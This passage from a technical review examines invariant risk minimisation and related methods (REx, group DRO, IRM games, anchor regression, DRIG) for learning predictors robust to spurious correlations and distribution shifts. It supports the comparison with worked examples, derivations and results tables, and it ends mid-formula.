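Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRMv1 on three text-classification tasks, each with two training environments. The tasks were to predict whether an Amazon book review was helpful, which of four topics a news article covered, and whether a film description was of a thriller or a romance. DistilBERT, a small language model that was kept frozen, converted each text into 768 numbers. The researchers trained only a linear classifier on these numbers, so both methods chose from the same set of classifiers.

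They created shortcuts, meaning easy spurious cues, in three ways:

- For a label-generated feature, they inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout the text. The word agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never at test. They also corrupted training labels at a rate of 20%.
- For confounding, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported this variable 1% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and always at test.
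- For selection bias, they inserted nothing but chose examples in which an existing feature, such as star rating or length, matched the label. The match rates were 70%, 90% and, at test, zero.

| Shortcut | Task | ERM, same distribution | IRM, same distribution | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Reviews | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Label-generated | News | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
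| Label-generated | Films | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounding | Reviews | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Confounding | News | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Confounding | Films | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection bias | Reviews | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| Selection bias | News | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Selection bias | Films | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

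IRM gained 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points when the shortcut reversed and lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. However, Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight by comparing accuracies under reversal, which is also a weakness of most Coloured MNIST experiments. Their search over penalty weights also casts doubt on the confounding results, because ERM beat IRM in every confounding condition when results were averaged over two shortcut strengths, whatever the task, penalty weight or level of label noise. They do not explain this conflict with their main results.

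They then narrowed the gap in shortcut strength between the two training environments while keeping the average fixed. With an average agreement of 85%, for example, a gap of 20 points means rates of 75% and 95%. With no gap, IRM reduces to ERM, as in the running example when both environments have the same s. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and IRM's accuracy under reversal tended to rise as the gap widened.

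Label noise also affected the comparison, because it weakens the genuine signal relative to the shortcut. On reviews with inserted words, ERM's accuracy under reversal fell from 41% with clean labels to 6% with 25% label noise, while IRM's stayed at about 67%. On news articles with clean labels, ERM scored higher than IRM (81% against 73%), presumably because the text predicts the topic so well that ERM gains little from the shortcut.

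Two further tests used less artificial shortcuts. In the first, models had to tell a mostly male profession from a mostly female one using Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies. The researchers resampled the biographies so that a person's gender was typical of the profession 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 0% at test. They also added 25% label noise to make gender a competitive cue.

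Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy under reversal from 43% to 79%. It helped more when the professions were similar (28% to 72%) than when they were dissimilar (58% to 85%). It improved accuracy for every pair, but for attorneys and paralegals it reached only 47%, slightly worse than guessing. The link between gender and profession occurs naturally in these data, but constructing the environments required gender annotations.

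The other test inserted actors' names into 5% of film reviews. Morgan Freeman went with positive reviews and Adam Sandler with negative ones, in 100% of insertions in one environment and 85% in the other. A weak penalty (λ = 10) raised overall test accuracy slightly, from 73.9% to 74.5%, but the model remained sensitive to the names. A strong one (λ = 100) had a larger effect:

| Training | Original reviews | Name agrees with label | Name contradicts label |
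|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

With the strong penalty, a misleading name reduced accuracy by only 4.9 points on average, because accuracy fell by 14.8 points on negative reviews but rose by 5.1 points on positive ones. The penalty had therefore reversed the response to one of the names instead of removing it.

### Genres and hospitals as environments

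Researchers who construct environments usually know which shortcut they want to remove. Practitioners often have to use existing divisions in the data, such as genre, hospital or year, and the shortcut's relationship to the label may not vary across them.

Dranker, He and Belinkov, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. According to Grunenwald and colleagues' review of this work, IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, and more when they differed in the strength of a known bias. One such bias is that annotators often use negation words when they write contradictions. This habit may well be similar in every genre, in which case comparing genres would not reveal it.

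Dranker and colleagues constructed better environments by first training a model on the biased feature alone, for instance by showing it only one of the two sentences. They then sorted the examples by whether this model was right and mixed them in different proportions. The method requires knowing the bias in advance, and the gains can be modest. In an experiment with artificial marker words that matched the label in 70% and 90% of training examples, ERM scored 79.2% and IRM scored 83.5% when the markers never matched the label. A model trained without markers scored 88.9%. IRM tended to beat ERM only when the bias was common and strong and the dataset was large.

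Hospitals are useful environments if the link between the shortcut and the label differs among them. Clinics that mark suspicious skin with ink at different rates would help to expose the ink as spurious. But if doctors at every hospital order a laboratory test for the same reasons, the link between test and disease can look stable until they change their practice. Hospitals may also differ in diagnostic criteria or disease rates, and then even the relationship that IRM should keep may vary.

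Ahuja and colleagues cite COVID-19 detectors that relied on the source of a chest X-ray instead of signs of disease in the lungs. In the extreme case, all the images of sick patients come from one hospital and all the images of healthy people from another. Treating each hospital as an environment would not help, because neither contains both labels.

Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance. Suppose we split the s = 10 data of the running example by the sign of Y. At X1 = 0, the average of Y is about 2.5 in the positive group and −2.5 in the negative group, so the causal relationship no longer looks stable.

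Zhou and colleagues recommend checking the diversity of the environments before blaming the algorithm for a failure. They calculate each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, find the range of those correlations across environments, and take the median range over all features. In the running example, the range is 0 for X1 and only 0.012 for X2. The median can be low even when a few features are very unstable, and a high median does not show whether the spurious relationships or the labelling rule changed.

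## Why can invariant risk minimisation fail even with suitable environments?

In exact IRM, the head can be any function and must be the best one in every environment. IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying the predictions by a constant would improve them. It can therefore accept predictors that exact IRM rejects, even with unlimited data from informative environments. IRM can also fail when samples are small, the network memorises the training set, or the optimisation is difficult.

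### The two-bit example

Kamath and colleagues reduce each Coloured MNIST image to two bits, X1 for the digit's shape and X2 for its colour. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 equals Y with probability 1 − α and −Y otherwise, and X2 equals Y with probability 1 − β and −Y otherwise. Each environment is a pair (α, β), and only β varies between environments. The loss is half the squared error.

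The original benchmark uses α = 0.25, with β = 0.1 and 0.2 in training. On this benchmark, the limit of IRMv1 as λ grows, which we call the linear form of IRM, finds the same predictor as exact IRM. At β = 0.9, that predictor has a loss of 0.375, compared with 0.985 for ERM.

Now suppose the training environments are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25). In both, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so the problem should be easier.

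| Predictor | Weights on (X1, X2) | Loss at (0.1, 0.2) | Loss at (0.1, 0.25) | Loss at (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | (0.692, 0.246) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | (0.8, 0) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear form of IRM | (0.625, 0.331) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The linear form relies on colour more than ERM does, and it has a higher loss when colour reverses. (Kamath and colleagues report 0.28 for ERM in the last column. The weights in the table give 0.30, which does not change the order.)

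A short calculation explains the result. Let B = 1 − 2β, the correlation between colour and label. For f = aX1 + bX2, the linear form's condition E[f²] = E[fY] becomes

a² + b² + 1.6abB = 0.8a + bB

This can hold for two different values of B only if a² + b² = 0.8a and 1.6ab = b. If b = 0, then a is either 0, which gives the zero predictor, or 0.8, which gives the exact IRM solution. If b is not zero, the second equation gives a = 0.625, and the first then gives b = ±0.331. Of these four solutions, the one with b = 0.331 has the lowest training loss.

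Adding more environments of this kind does not help, because the extra solutions satisfy the condition for every B. The linear form still gives the same predictor no matter how many environments with β below 0.28 we add. The extra solutions exist only if α is below about 0.146 or above 0.854, so the problem does not arise in the original benchmark, where α = 0.25.

The bad predictor passes the test because two errors cancel. At β = 0.2, it predicts 0.956 when both bits are +1, but the average label is 0.946. When only the shape bit is +1, it predicts 0.294, but the average label is 0.385. One prediction is too high and the other too low, so no rescaling improves the loss. A nonlinear head could correct the two predictions separately, but the corrections would differ between environments. When only the shape bit is +1, the average label is 0.385 at β = 0.2 and 0.5 at β = 0.25, so exact IRM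 rejects the predictor.

Huh and Baidya's *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) describes the general difference between exact IRM and its linear form. Exact IRM requires that a small adjustment to the predictions, given by any function of the predicted value, leaves the risk unchanged to first order in every environment. The linear form tests this only for rescaling.

A stronger penalty makes the IRMv1 solution worse here. As λ rises from zero, the solution moves from ERM to the linear form, and its weight on colour increases.

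Exact IRM can also fail when several predictors are truly invariant, because it can select one that performs badly at deployment. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two features that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3·X1 given X1 alone and 0.3·X2 given X2 alone, but no invariant predictor can use both features. The loss of 0.3·X1 is always 0.47, while the loss of 0.3·X2 is 0.47 + 0.09θ, where a higher θ means that X2 is more often zero. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects 0.3·X2 because its loss is lower. At deployment, θ can approach 1/3, where X2 is nearly always zero and the predictor is useless.

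### Sampling error

With finite data, the measured relationships differ slightly between environments even when the true ones are identical. Kamath and colleagues started with three two-bit environments in which α was 0.25 and β was 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the linear form found the shape-only predictor. To imitate these differences, they then changed each probability by at most 0.005. The linear form now returned the zero predictor, because no better predictor satisfied all three conditions exactly. IRMv1 gave similar results with and without the changes when λ was small, but at larger values it switched abruptly to the zero predictor.

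The running example is fragile for the same reason. Its two conditions describe ellipses that touch at the causal predictor (1, 0), and sampling error moves them. Without sampling error, doubling the s = 10 condition and subtracting the s = 20 condition gives b² = 0. With n examples per environment, the same calculation gives approximately b² = η near (1, 0), where η is a combination of the sample averages of the product of X1 and the noise in Y, with a standard deviation of about 28/√n.

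With a million examples per environment, that standard deviation is 0.028. In about half of all datasets, η is negative and the ellipses do not meet near (1, 0). In the other half, the weight on X2 is typically about 0.14. Halving this weight takes 16 times as much data, the same rate as in Ahuja and colleagues' bounds. With finite data, a very large λ is therefore counterproductive, because it enforces conditions that the true causal predictor does not exactly meet. Kamath and colleagues suggest increasing λ gradually with the amount of data. They also propose requiring the head to be only nearly optimal in each environment, but leave open how to do this in practice.

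### Networks that fit the training data exactly

If a network predicts every training label perfectly, its error is zero on each example, and so is the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty. This is true whichever features the network uses.

A spurious feature can go undetected even when the fit is imperfect. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the training risks sum to at most δ, the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L is the fastest rate at which the derivative can change as the multiplier changes. If the derivative is g, moving the multiplier downhill by |g|/L lowers the risk by at least g²/(2L). Since the risk cannot fall below zero, g² is at most 2L times the risk.

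In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) found that plain ERM, given enough training time on Coloured MNIST, reduced the IRMv1 penalty even though the penalty was not in its objective. The penalty helped only if they raised its weight at the right time, after about 100 passes through the data. Raising it earlier pushed the network towards a constant prediction, and raising it later left little signal because the network had begun to memorise the training data. They suggest waiting until training accuracy starts to exceed accuracy on held-out data from the same environments. This rule needs no test data, but they derived it from the same Coloured MNIST runs that support it.

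Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst group of training examples, has the same weakness. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested it on three tasks with known spurious features in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). In Waterbirds, the smallest group is water birds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training images. The other tasks were classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA), where the spurious feature is gender, and natural language inference (MultiNLI), where it is negation words. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group.

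| Task | Regularisation | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

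With standard regularisation, ERM and group DRO both reached at least 99% training accuracy on every group, so group DRO had almost no loss left to redistribute. Stronger regularisation prevented a perfect fit. ERM then performed poorly on the smallest groups, while group DRO performed better on them but lost one to three points of average accuracy with early stopping. Regularisation alone therefore doesn't solve the problem, but it leaves training loss that an objective comparing groups can act on. The same reasoning applies to IRMv1, and Yoshida and Slavakis cite work that prunes large networks for this purpose.

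### Optimisation and computational hardness

Standard optimisers of the IRMv1 objective sometimes stopped at poor local minima even in the two-bit problem, so Kamath and colleagues listed all the candidates to find the best solution.

They also trained neural networks on versions of Coloured MNIST matching the two settings above, using 100 randomly chosen training configurations for each method. On the original version, IRMv1 clearly had lower test loss than ERM, but the network with the lowest IRMv1 training objective did worse on the test environment than always predicting zero. With α = 0.1, the two methods performed about equally, although in theory IRMv1 should do worse. Imperfect optimisation may have kept the networks from reaching the bad solution.

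Better optimisers cannot solve the problem in general. Gu and colleagues prove that finding a set of features whose regression weights agree in two environments is NP-hard. They also prove that the problem remains hard when adding any further feature that improves the prediction would break the invariance, a condition that uniquely determines the best invariant predictor.

The proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. It converts the formula into covariance matrices for two environments, so that every invariant set of features corresponds to one satisfying assignment. A fast method of finding invariant sets would therefore solve 3SAT quickly. The result still holds when each feature is correlated with only a few others, and when the weights of all non-invariant sets differ widely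 between environments.

Sparse regression, which looks for a small set of useful features, is also hard in the worst case, but penalising the absolute values of the weights quickly gives reasonable predictions even when it picks the wrong features. Gu and colleagues show that no fast method can guarantee reasonable predictions for invariant prediction unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly. These are worst-case results, and ordinary datasets may be much easier.

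Gu and colleagues propose a method for such easier cases. It minimises the pooled squared error plus

γ · Σ_j w(j)|β_j|

where β_j is the weight on feature j, and w(j) measures how much predictions vary between environments when a regression includes that feature. A separate setting limits how much computation goes into finding each w(j).

In the running example, X1 has a coefficient of 1 in the one-feature regressions for both environments, so its penalty weight is zero, while X2's is positive. The objective is then the pooled error plus c|b|, with c proportional to γ. Its solution is b = (30 − c)/32 and a = 1 − b until c reaches 30, when the method recovers the causal predictor exactly. IRMv1 only approaches that predictor as λ tends to infinity. But the method depends on each cause having a stable relation to the label in these regressions, which can fail when several causes influence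 one another.

### Comparing risks or predictions instead of heads

Other methods replace IRM's condition on the head with a condition on another quantity. Risk extrapolation (REx), from Krueger and colleagues, makes the risks equal across environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) treats the environments as players in a game, and Huh and Baidya reverse the roles of label and prediction. The table gives each method's solution for the running example with unlimited data. For group DRO, each environment is a group.

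| Method | What it equalises or minimises | Weights on (X1, X2) | Mean squared error, reversed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear form of IRM | Sets the derivative of each risk with respect to a multiplier to zero | (1, 0) | 10 |
| Group DRO | Minimises the largest risk | (1/21, 20/21) | 75.3 |
| REx | Equalises the risks | (0, 1) | 81 |
| IRM games | Finds an equilibrium between the environments' heads | (1, 0) | 10 |
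| Huh and Baidya's invariance | Equalises the average prediction given the label | (1/16, 15/16) | 73.6 |

Group DRO minimises the error in the worst training environment, which amounts to ordinary training on reweighted environments. Arjovsky and colleagues obtain the weights by minimising a number M subject to R_e(f) − r_e ≤ M in every environment e, where r_e is that environment's baseline. Under standard conditions, the constraints' multipliers λ_e ≥ 0 add to 1 and satisfy Σ λ_e∇R_e(f) = 0 at the solution, so they serve as the weights. In the running example, the s = 20 environment always has at least as high a risk as the other, so it gets all the weight.

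**Risk extrapolation.** REx goes beyond reweighting by allowing negative weights on the environments with lower risks, which rewards a model for doing worse there. The simpler version, V-REx, minimises the sum of the risks plus a multiple of their variance. For the predictor aX1 + bX2, the risk in the running example is

s·[(a + b − 1)² + (b − 1)²] + b²

The risks at s = 10 and s = 20 can be equal only if the bracket is zero, which requires b = 1 and a = 0, the spurious predictor. Its risk is 1 in both training environments and 81 in the reversed one, where Y − X2 is 2Y minus noise. REx rejects the causal predictor because its training risks, 10 and 20, are unequal.

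The changing noise in Y causes this failure. REx treats the causal predictor's higher risk at s = 20 as instability, although no predictor that uses only X1 could avoid that risk. If the environments differed only in the noise in X2, the varying part of the risk would be b² times that noise variance. Equal risks would then require b = 0, and REx would find (1, 0). Krueger and colleagues derive both cases for general coefficients.

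Their simulations support this. When the noise in the effects varied, the mean squared error of the REx weights stayed below 0.01. When the noise in the label varied, it reached 19.2 for the weights on the effects in one set-up, compared with 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting the variance of Y from each risk did not correct this. In the running example, equalising R_e − 2s requires the bracket to equal 2, and the zero predictor has the lowest risk of all predictors that meet this condition. Subtracting the noise variance s would give the causal predictor, but nobody knows that variance before finding the causes.

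REx has an advantage over IRM when the inputs' distribution differs between environments but the noise does not. Krueger and colleagues made three versions of Coloured MNIST, with different mixes of classes, digits or shades in the training environments. They tried 340 random training settings at each of several levels of imbalance. At some strong levels, IRM did not exceed 50% accuracy with any setting. REx did better but was still hard to tune, exceeding 50% in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials on the three versions.

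In IRM games, each environment has its own head, and the model uses the average of the heads. Each environment changes its own head to lower its own risk, and at an equilibrium none can lower its risk further this way. If the heads are unrestricted, changing any one of them can move the average to any value, so at an equilibrium the average must be optimal for every environment, which is the IRM constraint. With a representation that keeps only X2, the optimal weight is 20/21 in one environment and 40/41 in the other, so no equilibrium exists and the updates would push the two heads in opposite directions forever. The game replaces IRM's nested optimisation with alternating updates, but it adds no information beyond what the environments already provide.

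Exact IRM compares the average label given the prediction across environments. Huh and Baidya instead compare the average prediction given the label, E_e[f(X)|Y]. This rules out the bad solution in the two-bit example, where the average of aX1 + bX2 given Y is (0.8a + bB)Y, which is the same for different values of B only if b = 0.

In the running example, however, the average of X1 given Y is Y/2 and the average of X2 given Y is Y in both environments. Every linear predictor therefore satisfies the alternative condition, and the ERM predictor has the lowest training error among them. The condition works when the environments change how the label produces the spurious feature, as they do in Coloured MNIST. Here that mechanism stays the same until deployment, and the only warning is the small change in the regression weights, which the condition does not use.

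### Repairs to the IRM penalty

Three repairs keep IRM's basic comparison but change what the training objective rewards.

An information-bottleneck penalty penalises the representation for retaining information. When two representations predict equally well, it can select the one without superfluous features. It is less useful when the spurious feature improves the training predictions. For a Gaussian prediction, information content rises with variance, so we can imitate the penalty by adding μE[f²] to the squared error. In the running example, this divides both ERM weights by 1 + μ. The model remains 15 times as reliant on X2 as on X1, so removing X2 still requires the invariance penalty.

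Yoshida and Slavakis apply the idea behind REx to the IRMv1 penalty. They first replace the square of the average derivative with the average of the squared derivatives over individual examples. The new penalty is never smaller than the original, and it is linear in the data distribution, which lets them extrapolate it beyond the training environments. One version penalises the worst extrapolated environment, and the other adds the variance of the penalty across environments.

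They tested this on simulated data with five causes and five effects, where the noise in the label was fixed. When the two training environments differed moderately, the worst-case version cut the mean squared error of the weights on the causes from 0.80 to 0.22. When the environments were more alike, it cut the error only from 1.42 to 1.01, which is no better than the error of 1 from giving the causes no weight. On images, the variance version raised IRMv1's accuracy on Coloured MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1%, but changed it by less than one percentage point on three other datasets. The worst-case version was less stable in large networks, probably because the worst environment kept switching during training.

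The new penalty also has a flaw that these simulations do not isolate. It averages squares over single examples, which amounts to using the faulty batch estimate described earlier with a batch size of one. On the running example, the averages for the two environments sum to 2,000 at the causal predictor and to about 221 at the ERM solution. The penalty therefore favours the spurious predictor, and a large enough λ leads to the zero predictor, the only linear predictor with no penalty.

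Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, address another weakness of averages. If most examples in an environment agree with the spurious feature, the few that contradict it barely affect that environment's derivative. Their method trains a second network to give more weight to difficult examples. The weights add to 1 within each environment, so a hard environment gets no more total weight than the others. A further term discourages this network from concentrating the weight on a few examples. If only the loss determined the weights, each would be proportional to exp(loss/β), where a larger β keeps the weights more even.

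The method uses the same weights for the risk and the invariance penalty. Wang and colleagues tested this choice on simulated data. A spurious feature matched the label in 99.9% and 90% of training examples but in at most 20% of test examples, and the features were much noisier at test. Accuracy on the worst group was 68.4% with shared weights and 60.5% when the weights applied only to the risk. The gain from sharing weights shrank to 3.2 points in the easiest of three settings.

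These averages come from three runs. In a separate comparison with five runs on the hardest setting, accuracy in the worst environment averaged 42%, with a standard deviation of 22 points, so the method is unreliable. Its gains over its closest predecessor on real data with known environments were also small. On CelebA, for example, it scored 73.6% against the predecessor's 72.8%.

Difficult examples may have wrong labels. When Wang and colleagues corrupted 10% of the CelebA training labels, two simpler rules that favour high-loss examples gave the corrupted ones about twice their proportional share of the weight, while the learned weights gave them almost exactly their proportional share. The learned weights achieved 51.5% accuracy in the worst environment, compared with 44.5% and 46.2% for the simpler rules, but uniform weights achieved 50.3%. On Adult, a dataset of census records, accuracy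 hardly changed when the researchers shuffled which examples belonged to which environment, so any gain there probably did not come from comparing environments.

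## What if shifts are limited in size rather than arbitrary?

A predictor that uses only the direct causes of the label keeps the same error however strongly the other features shift, as long as the equation for the label stays the same. But ignoring those other features makes it less accurate. In the running example, the causal predictor (1, 0) ignores X2, which raises the mean squared error on the pooled data from 0.94 to 15. Accepting that much extra error is reasonable if X2's relation to Y might reverse, but less so if the worst plausible problem is that the sensor for X2 drifts slightly out of calibration.

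Suppose the sensor adds a constant offset of at most t to X2 and nothing else changes. The residual moves by up to bt, so the worst-case mean squared error is the pooled error plus b²t². This is the same objective as with the penalty on X2 when λ = t², so the best weights are a = (1 + t²)/(16 + t²) and b = 15/(16 + t²).

| Largest offset in X2 | Best weights | Worst-case error, best weights | Worst-case error, ERM | Worst-case error, causal |
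|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.06, 0.94) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 15 |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.75) | 3.75 | 4.45 | 15 |
| 4 | (0.53, 0.47) | 7.97 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | (0.87, 0.13) | 13.1 | 88.8 | 15 |

Even ERM does better than the causal predictor until the offset reaches 4, or about 0.7 standard deviations of X2 in the pooled data. With the best weights, the worst-case error is 15(1 + t²)/(16 + t²), which is below the causal predictor's error of 15 for every finite t. So if the offset has any known limit, some other predictor has a better worst case than the causal one.

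### How a shift changes the residual

The same reasoning applies to shifts that move the label too. A linear predictor with weights w has the residual Y − w·X. If a shift moves the features by D and the label by d, the residual changes by

d − w·D

Suppose the shift is independent of the original residual, which has mean zero. The cross term in the squared error then averages to zero, so the mean squared error rises by E[(d − w·D)²].

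If the label does not move, d = 0 and the increase is

E[(w·D)²] = wᵀ E[DDᵀ] w

This is exactly the Jacobian penalty with S = E[DDᵀ], and a directional penalty if all the shifts lie along one line.

If d is not zero, the increase vanishes when w·D = d, so the prediction should change by the same amount as the label. A Jacobian penalty on the same direction instead pushes w·D towards 0, which discourages the prediction from changing with the label.

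### Three shifts in the running example

Adding 1 to the equation for X1, X2 or Y affects the residual differently in each case, because the change passes to every variable further down the causal chain.

| Equation shifted by 1 | Movement of (X1, X2) | Movement of Y | Change in residual | Weights that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 − a − b | a + b = 1 |
| X2 | (0, 1) | 0 | −b | b = 0 |
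| Y (its own noise) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 − b | b = 1 |

A shift in X1 does not increase the error of either the ERM predictor or the causal predictor, because each predictor's weights sum to 1. A Jacobian penalty on this direction, λ(a + b)², would increase the error. As λ grows, the weights tend to (−15/16, 15/16), so the prediction no longer changes when a shift in X1 changes Y. The training error rises to 15.9, and a shift of size t in X1 adds t² to the error.

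The other two shifts require opposite responses from the model, but they move the inputs in the same way, so the inputs alone are not enough to distinguish them. Suppose Y is the severity of an illness and X2 is a laboratory reading that rises with it. The model should ignore a rise in the readings if the machine is out of calibration, but it should predict more severe illness if the readings rose because patients are sicker for some unrecorded reason.

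When both can happen, the best weights are a compromise. Let v1, vY and v2 be the mean squares of the noise terms in X1, Y and X2 at deployment, including any shifts, and let the three terms be uncorrelated. The mean squared error is

v1(1 − a − b)² + vY(1 − b)² + v2·b²

and the minimum is at b = vY/(vY + v2) and a = 1 − b. The causal predictor is the limit in which X2's noise is far larger than Y's. It is therefore best against arbitrarily large shifts in X2, but a poor choice against shifts in Y's own noise. There, a shift of size t adds t² to the causal predictor's error and only t²/256 to ERM's.

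This analysis does not cover the reversed environment, which shifts X2 by −2Y. That shift depends on the label, so it is correlated with the residual of most predictors, and the cross term does not vanish.

### Anchor regression

Rather than ask a designer to specify the shifts, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, estimate them from differences in the training data. They use an anchor, a variable that influences the system without being influenced by it, such as the date or the hospital. When the anchor is an environment label, and the variables have an overall mean of zero, anchor regression minimises

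Σ_e p_e [ Var_e(Y − w·X) + γ · (E_e[Y − w·X])² ]

where p_e is environment e's share of the data. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error. With γ = 0, the method ignores differences between the environments' means. As γ grows, it pushes the mean residual towards zero in every environment. If the anchor affects the label only through the features, and shifts them in enough directions, the limit is the vector of causal coefficients.

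If environment e's average features differ from the overall average by D_e and its average label by d_e, its mean residual is d_e − w·D_e. When the average label is the same everywhere, anchor regression is ERM plus a Jacobian penalty with weight γ − 1 and S = Σ p_e·D_e·D_eᵀ, by the calculation above. The penalised directions come from the environments, so a designer doesn't need to know them in advance. When the average label also varies, anchor regression's penalty encourages predictions to follow it.

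The worst-case guarantee assumes that a system of linear equations with fixed coefficients and a unique solution generates the features, the label and any hidden variables. It also assumes that the anchor is independent of the noise and adds a shift to some of these equations, possibly including the label's. Let Σ be the average of vvᵀ over the training shifts v. Then the anchor regression objective equals the largest mean squared error under any shift v for which γΣ − vvᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. In every direction, such a shift is at most √γ times the root-mean-square training shift, so γ = 4 covers shifts up to twice that size.

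The proof starts from the residual, which in a linear system is c·(ε + v), where ε is the noise and the vector c depends on w. Its mean square is E[(c·ε)²] + (c·v)². The limit on v implies that (c·v)² is at most γcᵀΣc, and the shift v = √γ·Σc/√(cᵀΣc) reaches that value. The term cᵀΣc is the average squared mean residual, which γ multiplies in the objective.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an example that has a hidden confounder H. The anchor A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, X = A + H + noise, and Y = X + 2H + noise, where H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, ordinary least squares gives 5/3, and anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 9/7. The table shows the error of each coefficient when a fixed shift t replaces A at deployment.

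| Shift t in X | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5 |

Anchor regression has the best worst-case performance for shifts up to √5, or about 2.2, and it outperforms the causal coefficient for shifts up to about 3.5. In a companion example where the shift acts on H instead of X, the causal coefficient did worse than both of the other methods at every shift size tested.

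In the running example, every variable has mean zero in both environments, so the mean residuals are zero for all weights and anchor regression returns the ERM solution for every γ. Suppose instead that s = 10 in both environments and X2 has an offset of +1 in one and −1 in the other. The penalty then acts only on X2, and b = 10/(11 + γ), which tends to zero as γ grows.

### Anchor regression on real data

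Rothenhäusler and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. from temperature, humidity and wind speed, using 17,379 observations from 2011 and 2012. Each day was one level of the anchor. They split the data into five consecutive blocks and tested on each block after training on the other four. With γ at about 2, the 90th percentile of the daily errors was 10% lower for anchor regression than for least squares. They chose that γ on the test blocks, so the gain is somewhat overstated.

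They also looked for gene associations that recur across 13 human tissues. Associations that stayed strong for every γ between 0 and 1 reappeared in other tissues more often than those chosen by the lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero. This is evidence about which associations are stable, but not about prediction. The lasso explained an average of 37% of the variance within a tissue, but none when applied to a different tissue.

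Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They combined nine intensive-care databases from three continents, with 400,000 patients, to predict circulatory failure, kidney injury and two related blood measurements. In the main analysis, they kept three databases for testing only, including one from a Chinese children's hospital. Anchor methods improved performance on unseen databases, mainly on those least like the training data. Some of these results come from a version that replaces the linear predictor with an ensemble of decision trees, which has no comparable worst-case guarantee. Londschien and colleagues also found that the external data stopped being useful once a hospital had enough patients of its own.

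### Rare shifts and unequal noise

Anchor regression protects against an ellipsoid of shifts, which can be a poor fit to the shifts that actually occur. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example in which 90% of the data has shifts of ±1 in one feature and 10% has shifts of ±3 in another. The mean squared shift is 0.9 for both features. Covering the rare shifts requires γ = 10, but that value also protects against shifts of ±3 in the first feature, where none exceeded 1. This unnecessary protection reduces accuracy on the common environments.

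Londschien replaces the average of the squared mean residuals with their average over the worst fraction α of the data. With α = 0.1, the method covers the rare shifts at γ = 1. If α is no larger than the smallest environment's share of the data, the set of shifts it protects against is the smallest convex set that contains all the training shifts and their negatives, scaled by √γ.

The same work relaxes an assumption of the original theorem by requiring only that the noise be uncorrelated with the anchor, so the noise variance can differ between environments. The guarantee then refers to the average noise level, and an unusually noisy environment can still have a higher error. This is deliberate, as the method reweights only the mean residuals, whereas Group DRO gives all its weight to the noisier environment in the running example.

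Small environments are a further problem for both versions, because sampling error inflates the estimate of each squared mean residual by the residual variance divided by the number of examples. If all environments have n examples, the penalty on the true mean residuals is effectively no stronger than γ = n.

### DRIG: shifts in variance as well as the mean

Environments often differ in how much their variables fluctuate. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, developed Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG) to use these differences too. DRIG minimises

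R_0(w) + γ · Σ_e ω_e [ R_e(w) − R_0(w) ]

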